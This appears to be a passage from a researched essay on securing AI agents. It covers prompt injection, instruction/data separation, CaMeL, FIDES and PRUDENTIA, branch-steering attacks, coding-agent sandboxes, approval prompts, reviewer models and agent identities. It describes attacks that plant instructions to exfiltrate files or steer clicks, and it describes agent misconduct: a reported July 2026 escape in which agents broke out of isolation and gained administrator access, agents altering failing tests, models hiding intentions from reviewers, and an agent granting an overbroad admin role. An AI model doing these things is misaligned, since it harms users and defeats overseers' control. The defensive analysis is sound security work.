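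Outside controls also can't prevent harm that the agent's permissions allow. If Ben lets an agent edit a report and email it to his manager, the monitor can't stop it from inserting a false figure. Only the model, or a person who reads the report, can catch that. The strongest version of the recommendation therefore uses hard limits for actions that people can specify in advance, and training for choices that require judgement within those limits.

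### Will designers make the change?

The prediction is less certain than the recommendation, but attackers are already creating pressure for the change. OpenClaw had more than 100 recorded vulnerabilities within about five months of its release, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills. Sandboxes are already available for the main coding agents.

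On earlier platforms, however, the need to keep existing software working delayed stronger boundaries, and the same problem is growing quickly for agents. Marketplaces offered more than a million agent skills by spring 2026, and some of them will stop working if an agent loses its broad access to files and the shell.

AI could remove another old obstacle, the tedium of writing detailed rules. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* points out that nobody wants to write 100 lines of permissions for one script, run it, and find out which permissions are missing, and that an AI could do this very quickly. But if a model writes the rules for Ben's agent, a mistake may expose the salary file even though the monitor enforces every rule. Someone still has to check that the rules match what Ben wanted, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to automate that check.

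## Separating instructions from data in AI agents

The comparison between AI systems and operating systems is weakest when it comes to separating instructions from data. A processor with no-execute memory can block code from running in pages marked as data. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and any part of that sequence can affect what it does next.

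Suppose Ben has an assistant that can read his email, open his files and send messages. He asks it to summarise the morning's email and send the summary to Cara. In one of the emails, Ann asks the assistant to forward Ben's salary file to her. The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, Ben's request and the emails into one text, with markers to show where each part begins.

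The markers are tokens too. Training makes the model likely to treat Ben's request as the task and the emails as material, but nothing stops it from also treating Ann's sentence as a task. If it does, it becomes a confused deputy and sends her the file. Ann can cause this just by sending Ben an email, without exploiting a programming error or having access to his computer.

### The comparison with SQL injection

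Databases had a similar problem. Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a staff directory builds each command by pasting in the name a user types. In an attack called SQL injection, the user types text that ends the name early and continues with a command of their own, and the database carries it out.

Programmers can prevent this with a prepared statement. The program first sends the command with a blank where the name belongs, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then sends the name. Whatever Ann types, the database only compares it with the names it has stored.

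*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites prepared statements and no-execute memory as precedents for separating instructions from data in agents. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is misleading. The Centre thinks prompt injection may never be fully removed, because a model has no internal boundary between instructions and data.

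The Centre is right about the difference. A database can compare a name with others without interpreting it, but a model has to interpret Ann's email to summarise it, using the same mechanism that interprets Ben's request. Leaving a blank in the prompt for the email wouldn't help, because the model would still have to interpret the text that filled it.

### Training models to tell them apart

Developers have tried to create the missing boundary inside the model. Spotlighting marks or encodes text to indicate its source. Prompt sandwiching repeats Ben's request after the emails. Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, so that Ben's request outranks anything in an email. StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples with planted instructions until it ignores them. Some products add a detector, a separate model that looks for injected instructions.

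Christodorescu and colleagues compare relying on training to separate instructions from data with building memory protection on a no-execute bit that works only some of the time. How often the training works depends on the attacker. The inventors of these defences had mostly tested them against fixed lists of known attacks, and many reported attack success rates near zero.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt. Some were meant to stop users from misusing a model, and the rest targeted prompt injection. In a typical attack, a program proposed wordings, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best wordings to write the next batch. Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

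As few as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks got past spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but over 95 per cent of the adaptive ones succeeded. Against Meta SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2 per cent for fixed attacks to 96 per cent for adaptive ones. The best of four detectors failed 71 per cent of the time. Many successful attacks presented the malicious action as a step that the user's task required. Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's task, does little against this because the malicious action appears to be part of that task.

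The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of a selected set of scenarios, and the participants together succeeded in all of them.

All 12 defences failed as security boundaries, because a boundary has to withstand determined attackers. The attack success rates don't show which defence is best, since each had its own test. They also don't predict how often ordinary attacks succeed, because the attackers in these tests had a lot of computing power and detailed feedback.

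### Newer models

Models have improved since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attackers usually had to conceal the attack as well as cause harm. In one scenario, they had to write a fake marketing email that made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

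Some attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so most real attackers would find it harder to succeed.

By autumn 2026, fewer than 1 per cent of the attacks collected in that competition worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To test whether the problem was solved, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an attacker from 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026). The table shows the percentage of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker.

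| Model under attack | First 150 attempts | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon is far more resistant than the other models, but it is also the best attacker. When the three Flash models ran the attack, Argon resisted in every scenario for the first 150 attempts. Only attackers running on Argon itself lowered that to 87 per cent. Better models may therefore strengthen both attack and defence.

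Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models and had the attackers aim for harmless but irrelevant actions, such as logging someone's vital signs during a request to book a tutor. They wanted to measure whether a model sticks to its user's instructions, separately from whether it recognises harm. A request to forward a salary file looks more suspicious, so Argon might resist Ann more often than these figures suggest. Even so, the researchers concluded that defences should probably not rely on hardening the model alone.

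### CaMeL: planning before reading

Another approach is to give the model that reads Ann's email no power to act, since it may obey the email. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model plans the work and never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools.

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a working system based on this idea. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. Ben's request would go through them as follows.

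1. The planning model sees Ben's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the morning's messages, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the result to Cara.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It stores the emails in a variable and labels them with their source. The planning model never sees them.
3. The quarantined model reads the emails, including Ann's, and writes the summary. Even if it obeys Ann, it can only return text.
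4. The interpreter labels the summary as derived from the emails.
5. Before sending the summary, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Cara's address came from Ben's request, so a reasonable policy lets the email go.

Ann's attack fails because no line of the program opens the salary file, and nothing in her email can add one. This resembles control-flow integrity in ordinary programs. Untrusted data can affect which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't create a new one.

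The labels matter more when the plan does use private data. Suppose Ben asks the assistant to send the salary file to the address in his accountant's latest message, but Ann has forged that message, so the address comes from her. If the policy says that the file may go only to people who are allowed to read it, the interpreter blocks the email without having to detect the forgery.

This guarantee doesn't depend on how Ann words her message, so an adaptive attacker can't defeat it by rewording, but it does depend on the interpreter, which has had flaws. One flaw was that the interpreter missed some of the implicit flows Denning described in 1976, so a variable could keep its "trusted" label when its value depended on untrusted data.

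### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger gap where agents use other agents as tools. Suppose Ben's assistant sends the message "Send this to Cara", followed by the summary, to a second assistant that handles outgoing mail. The second assistant treats the whole message as its user's request. If the summary still contains Ann's instruction, the second assistant's planning model reads that instruction as trusted text.

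The researchers demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague over Slack. An instruction planted in the database made the last agent also email the applicants' details to an outside address.

The repair, multi-CaMeL, works much like a prepared statement. One agent sends another a trusted instruction and, separately, a set of named values that the receiving planner can use but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. A blank works here because the planner doesn't need to read the value that fills it.

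In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The models differed widely without CaMeL, with attacks succeeding 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. Tests with fixed attacks like these are no longer very informative about the newest models.

CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On 112 tasks involving industrial equipment, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Most failures occurred because an agent's plan lacked a step that turned out to be necessary partway through the task.

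### FIDES: planning one step at a time

Microsoft's FIDES doesn't require the assistant to fix its whole plan at the start. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how it gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it. When the assistant combines data, the result is trusted only if all its sources are, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If Ben and Cara may read one file and Ben and Ann may read another, only Ben may read a text that draws on both.

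FIDES also gives the planning model a label. When the planner fetches Ben's emails, FIDES replaces each untrusted part with the name of a variable. The planner can pass these variables to a quarantined model for summarising, then send the result to Cara, without reading any of the text. If the planner reads a variable's contents, FIDES treats everything it does afterwards as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as changing a password.

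FIDES also allows a compromise. Suppose Ben asks the assistant to add a meeting to his calendar if any email requests one. The planner can ask the quarantined model whether any email does, and allow only "yes" or "no" as the answer. Ann may be able to make the answer wrong, but she can't fit an instruction into it, so the policy can let the planner act on the answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in four settings. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without label checks. With the checks on, no real attack succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES. The table gives the percentage of tasks each completed when not under attack.

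| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. Hiding untrusted text recovered part of that loss, except in travel, where the policy already allowed most of what the basic agent needed to do. A better model also helped. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

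### PRUDENTIA: fewer requests for approval

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like this are unfair to FIDES. Few people would let an unprotected agent make payments without asking, and many real agents request approval before every consequential action. An agent with labels has to ask only when an action would break the policy. A fairer comparison would therefore measure how much each agent can do without asking.

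The PRUDENTIA system appears to have the best results so far for this approach. It adds to FIDES by giving the planning model the labels and policies, so that the planner can look for a way to do the task without breaking the policies. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 per cent of tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the whole test), though it completed slightly fewer tasks.

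On a second benchmark, which used copies of GitLab and Reddit, attackers diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. However, the tasks suited PRUDENTIA because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post, and never needed to read what strangers had written.

### Instructions that the agent should follow

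Some tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. If Cara emails Ben a list of ten jobs and he asks his assistant to do them, the instructions he wants it to follow are in an email. An agent may also have to read a web page to learn how to use a tool. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with loading new code into a running program, a useful technique that has always been hard to secure.

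This matters more for some kinds of work than for others. In AgentDojo, the right steps depend on what the agent reads in only 5 per cent of office tasks, but in about 43 per cent of Slack tasks and 44 per cent of banking tasks. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks many of these tasks by design.

PRUDENTIA lets Ben endorse the email. Once he confirms that he trusts Cara's list, the assistant can do all ten jobs without asking about each one. But his endorsement would also cover a list that Ann forged or an eleventh job that she added. The tests assumed that users would make the right decision.

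Browsers handle a similar problem by limiting a script according to where it came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a verified source, such as signed documentation, could likewise justify looser limits. But a signature shows only who wrote an instruction, not whether following it is safe. For tasks like these, the National Cyber Security Centre's view seems right. CaMeL can stop an email from adding steps to a plan, but when Ben wants emails to add steps, somebody still has to decide which ones to allow.

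### Labels that spread

A model mixes everything it reads, and nobody can yet reliably tell which inputs affected a given output, so the safe rule is to give the output the restrictions of every input. Under this rule, after an assistant reads a few emails and web pages, almost everything it writes is treated as untrusted and almost nobody is allowed to read it. The time-sharing system ADEPT-50 had the same problem because its security labels could only rise.

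CaMeL and FIDES slow the buildup of restrictions by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, but a summary of twenty emails still carries the restrictions of all twenty. Costa and colleagues point to a method that estimates which messages influenced an answer and regenerates it from only those, so the new answer needs fewer restrictions. Researchers could also remove one input at a time and measure how the agent's actions change. These methods could make labels more precise, but tracking information accurately through a language model remains unsolved.

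### False data without instructions

Ann can also do harm without giving the assistant a new task. She might write an email that causes the quarantined model to return an empty summary, or she might falsely write that a meeting has moved to Thursday. CaMeL would carry out Ben's plan exactly and send Cara the wrong information. Data-only attacks on ordinary programs bypass control-flow integrity in much the same way.

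The danger is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found this when they adapted CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might appear, including cookie notices and failed clicks. The average plan had 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. The adapted agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

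Those branches give an attacker more to exploit. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already had a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. They call this attack branch steering. A policy on clicks can't easily prevent it, because a click has no fixed effect.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents one response, COBRA, which sets limits for each branch before the agent starts, such as which websites it may contact. These limits could stop a branch for closing cookie notices from opening an unfamiliar site, whatever the agent clicks on. The same kind of limit wouldn't stop Ann's false meeting date from reaching Cara, because Ben's assistant is supposed to send her whatever information the emails contain.

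## Permissions, roles and isolation for AI agents

Text from outside can still steer an agent, and the damage this can do depends largely on what the agent can reach. Operating systems have long limited what ordinary programs can reach, and a coding agent shows how far the same mechanisms apply to AI agents. Suppose an automatic test of the holiday pay calculation in Ben's payroll program starts to fail, and he asks an agent to fix it.

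### What the agent needs

An agent fixing a failing test may need more access than it first seems to, because the test may depend on a running database or the fault may be in a package somebody else wrote.

| | What Ben could list in advance | What the agent may turn out to need |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The project's folder | A shared library in another folder |
| Commands | The test program and git, which tracks changes to code | Docker, to start a test database |
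| Network | None | The site that supplies packages, and the database on the same machine |
| Passwords and keys | None | A key for the company's private packages |

To choose from the last column, Ben would have to find the fault himself, which is the job he wants to hand over. An agent often generates new code for each request, as Microsoft (2026) points out, and what it finds in one step determines what it needs for the next. So a list of permissions fixed in advance, like an Android app's, doesn't suit it.

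If Ben grants everything in both columns at the start, Ann can plant an instruction in a package's documentation that makes the agent send her the key. If he grants only the first column, the agent may get stuck. The main coding agents can do routine work within set limits and refer anything outside them to the user or a second model.

### Sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have a sandbox in which the operating system restricts what the agent's commands can do. The table compares the two sandboxes when the agent runs on a user's own computer, based on Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

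| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The project's folder and a temporary folder | The project's folder and temporary folders |
| Network access | Sites that the user or a reviewing model has approved | Off until the user allows it |
| Windows without its Linux layer | No sandbox | A separate Windows version |
| The agent's own settings in the project | Commands can't change them | Commands can't change them |

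A command in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each site's name against a list and makes connections on the command's behalf. This should stop the attack that smuggled a key out through ping, because ping doesn't use the proxy.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out secret keys, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

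The sandbox leaves several gaps. By default, commands can read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user blocks access to them. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, under rules that Claude Code checks itself. A user who wants one boundary around everything has to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine. The proxy normally doesn't decrypt traffic, so a command that is allowed to reach a large site such as GitHub may be able to leak data through it.

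Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database software can't connect from there because that software ignores the proxy. Ben's test may now fail because of the sandbox instead of the original fault. He can exempt certain Docker commands from the sandbox, but they then run with all his rights. Docker also takes its instructions from a file in the project's folder. The sandbox lets the agent edit that file, so the agent can control what Docker does outside the sandbox.

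Claude Code can also ask to repeat a blocked command outside the sandbox. If Ben has already written a rule allowing that command, it runs again without a prompt. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. An administrator can change both settings.

Codex has stricter defaults, but a user can remove the sandbox and all approval prompts with a single option, nicknamed "yolo". Its cloud version partly solves the failing-test problem by splitting the work into two phases. During setup, the container has network access and any secrets needed to install packages. OpenAI's software then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts. This works well if Ben knows which packages the test needs, but not if the agent's task is to find the missing package.

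Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs. Many users avoid that work by approving whatever the agent asks for.

### Approval prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they examine some requests more closely than others. The high acceptance rate for prompts doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most commands are harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

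Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Android users had similarly stopped reading permission lists that appeared with almost every app.

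The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ben would, and real users may be more careful. Having less to lose doesn't explain the decline during a session as well, because that was also true early in the session.

People also write rules to reduce the number of approval prompts. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Python can run any program, so such a rule permits almost anything. One user's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox.

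Actions inside a sandbox don't need approval, so the agent interrupts users less often. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user. A second model reviewed them instead, allowing 713 and refusing seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

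### A model as the reviewer

Anthropic began making this kind of review the default for Claude Code on most of its paid plans in August 2026. Codex offers it as an option. By default, Codex runs in an operating-system sandbox and a person approves exceptions, while Claude Code on those plans uses a reviewing model and has no sandbox unless the user turns one on.

In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewing model blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked six that it had allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

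In a separate test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at prompt injection. None succeeded against the three Claude models with automatic review. Without review, only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average against those models, so the result shows little about how effective the reviewer is. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, review reduced the success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. The attackers had prepared their attacks against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the models tested.

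A reviewing model is separate from the agent, as a reference monitor should be, but nobody can analyse it completely. Attackers can also try to manipulate it into approving commands it should refuse, as testers at OpenAI did with that company's reviewer. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's reviewer, it missed 12 per cent of the attacks, and it still missed 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. The data company Snowflake offers a similar reviewer for its coding agent, but its *Permission modes* warns that the reviewer "isn't a security boundary".

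These reviewers seem clearly better than a tired person clicking "approve", but they are a poor substitute for a sandbox, which can block every connection to an unapproved site whatever reason the agent gives.

### Separate accounts for agents

An agent in a sandbox may still act as Ben. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) described a preview feature for Windows 11 that gives an agent its own standard account and a contained workspace. Windows can then distinguish the agent's requests from Ben's, and the salary file's access list can leave the agent out. The confused deputy at Tymshare lacked this separation between subjects.

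The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so enables it for every user of the computer, according to *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, a guide on the Windows 11 Forum.

An account gives the agent a separate identity, but someone still has to decide what it can access. Alpert (2025), in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, complains that desktop systems have no good way to allow access to everything except a password manager, a bank and a few secret keys. People keep all of these under one account because, until recently, only the owner used it. Alpert suggests running agents in the cloud, or letting browsers grant access one site at a time, since browsers already isolate sites from each other.

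In June 2026 Microsoft previewed Microsoft Execution Containers, a more flexible system in which a developer declares what an agent may do and Windows enforces the limits. At launch, however, Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reported that, according to the project's code repository, people should not yet treat any of its profiles as a security boundary. In November Microsoft connected the containers to its management tools. According to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), administrators can now find 60 types of agent on company computers, including Claude Code and Codex, and restrict the ones they haven't approved.

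### Identity and roles

A company with thousands of agents also needs to know which agent did what and on whose behalf. Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations registered more than 50 million agents in its Agent 365 service in the six months after launch, and named ownership as one of the questions this raises. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says its identity service, Entra, will help distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

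NIST, which helped to standardise role-based access control, is now considering how to apply existing identity and authorisation standards to AI agents. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on the subject, which proposed a demonstration project and asked for comments as an early step towards guidance.

Roles carry over well to agents that work through a service that already checks them. Snowflake applies its existing roles to every query its coding agent makes. If the agent connects with a teller's role, it can't read data restricted to supervisors, whatever instructions it has picked up. But the roles don't protect the user's own machine, because Snowflake doesn't sandbox scripts that the agent runs there.

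Sessions, from the formal model of roles, are also useful for agents. Ben could let an agent use his "reader" role and keep his "approver" role inactive. But an agent's needs depend on the task, and creating a role for every task would lead to role explosion.

Agents can also assign roles that are too broad. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control, and the automatic reviewer blocked the grant.

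Agents also make separation of duties harder to enforce. Suppose Ann creates a payment, and her agent, which has its own account and an "approver" role, approves it. The bank's software records two identities, but one person may have made both decisions. To prevent this, the identity system has to record that the agent belongs to Ann, and the payment application has to treat Ann and her agents as one person when it checks for separation of duties.

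### Agent operating systems

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new operating system layer for agents. It argues that many existing controls run in the same process as the agent and inspect only the tool call the agent requests. A tool may then start another program that does something the request didn't mention. The proposed layer compares the declared action with the system calls made by the tool and its child processes. It also gives agents cryptographic identities and labels the items in their long-term memory by source.

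In *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent declares the files, sites and tools it needs in a written manifest before it runs, and the system builds an environment containing only those. If the manifest doesn't list network access, the environment has no network calls for the agent to misuse. Passwords stay in a gateway outside the environment, which makes approved connections for the agent.

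Both papers list designs and analyses, not experiments, as their contributions, so they provide no measured evidence that either system stops more attacks or completes more tasks than existing sandboxes. AgenticOS would also bring back Ben's original difficulty, because its agent can't add permissions while it runs. Whoever writes the manifest has to anticipate the cause of the failing test. Zhao and colleagues assume that manifests come from a trusted source, which leaves this step, the hardest one, to that person.

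### Turning a wish into a rule

The first objection to relying on outside controls is that people express what they want in ordinary language, while a reference monitor needs exact rules. Suppose Ben tells the agent to fix the test "but stay away from the live payroll system". A rule that blocks the live database's usual address would not stop a script in the project that might reach the same database under another name, or a test that might send messages to a queue the live system reads. Ben plainly meant to forbid both.

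*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out what a correct translation would require. If *N* is the instruction in natural language and *P* is the formal policy, then for every action *a* and every state *s* that the system can reach:

*N* permits *a* in *s* exactly when *P* permits *a* in *s*

Nobody can check this directly, because *N* is ambiguous. The paper divides the problem into three parts.

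- The policy needs definitions of the words in the instruction. Somebody has to specify which machines make up "the live payroll system", and the instruction itself rarely does.
- Somebody needs a way to check that the instruction and the policy agree. Restricting people to a few standard forms of instruction might make that check more reliable, though it would still sometimes be wrong.
- The program that writes the policy should come with a limit on how far its result can differ from the instruction. It should also be able to update the policy as the task develops.

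All three are open research problems. Existing systems usually have a language model produce the translation and use it without proof that it is correct.

Many useful rules, however, are already exact and need no translation. "No network access" and "write only in this folder" hold even if "live" is badly defined. Ben could also run the test on a machine that can't reach the live database under any name. Coarse limits like these block some legitimate work, but they leave fewer decisions that depend on interpreting a sentence. They don't help with requests that are inherently about meaning, such as "don't share anything embarrassing".

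### Harm within the rules

The second objection is that a permitted action can still be harmful. Ben's agent has to be able to edit the project's files, so it could delete the failing test or change the expected answer to match the faulty one. The failure would disappear and staff would receive the wrong holiday pay, even though the agent had stayed within its permissions. The agent could also leave a flaw in code that Ben later runs on the live system with his own rights, outside any sandbox.

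Harm can also come from combining permitted steps. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that may read internal data, summarise it and write a report. Each step is legitimate, but together they could reveal a secret to someone who shouldn't have it. Information-flow labels can catch some of these cases, but they can't be used to tell that an altered test is dishonest.

Access rules therefore can't show whether a model's aims are good, and reviewing its requests doesn't either. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because its requests may look harmless or it may act entirely inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

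Security rules don't depend on knowing people's aims. A bank doesn't know whether a teller is honest, so it limits what any teller can do alone and has someone else check large payments. A company can do the same with an agent by keeping it away from the live system and having a person read its changes before anyone uses them. This limits the harm a badly motivated model can do, but doesn't improve its motives. As models produce more work than people can read, the checking becomes less reliable, and training models to have good aims matters more.

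### The July 2026 incident

The third objection is that a capable enough agent will find a way through any boundary. In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents in internal training and evaluations with some of the models' internal safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they got past those limits, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they did this while pursuing their evaluation tasks, and no outside attacker directed them.

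The paper explains the failure through three old principles. Complete mediation failed because OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections but not everything that a shared service would do on their behalf, which made the service a confused deputy. Secure information flow failed because the same service let supposedly separate agents exchange messages. Least privilege failed because the agents could turn access meant for one narrow purpose into much wider access.

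On one reading, OpenAI built the containment badly, because security engineers have had names and remedies for all of its failures since the 1970s. The paper takes this view and concludes that designers should apply the principles to the whole boundary, including shared services and indirect routes. It concedes that this is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services, and that the rules must still let agents do useful work.

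On the other reading, nobody should rely on containment to hold a capable model. OpenAI had skilled engineers and strong reasons to get the boundary right, but it still overlooked a route that its agents found. Many agents can search for such routes at once, and AI is making flaws in the boundary itself easier to find. Naming the principle that an escape violated afterwards doesn't show that the next design will avoid similar mistakes, because almost any successful attack violates one.

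The incident supports the second reading for the kind of containment OpenAI used, which depended on complex shared services. It is weaker evidence about a boundary small enough to analyse completely, just as the tiger teams' successes in the 1970s were weak evidence about the security kernels that Anderson's panel wanted to build. Such a boundary would be easiest to build for an agent that needs no outside services. Ben's agent may need packages, a database and a key to fix one test, and each of these adds software that could act on the agent's behalf in ways nobody intended.
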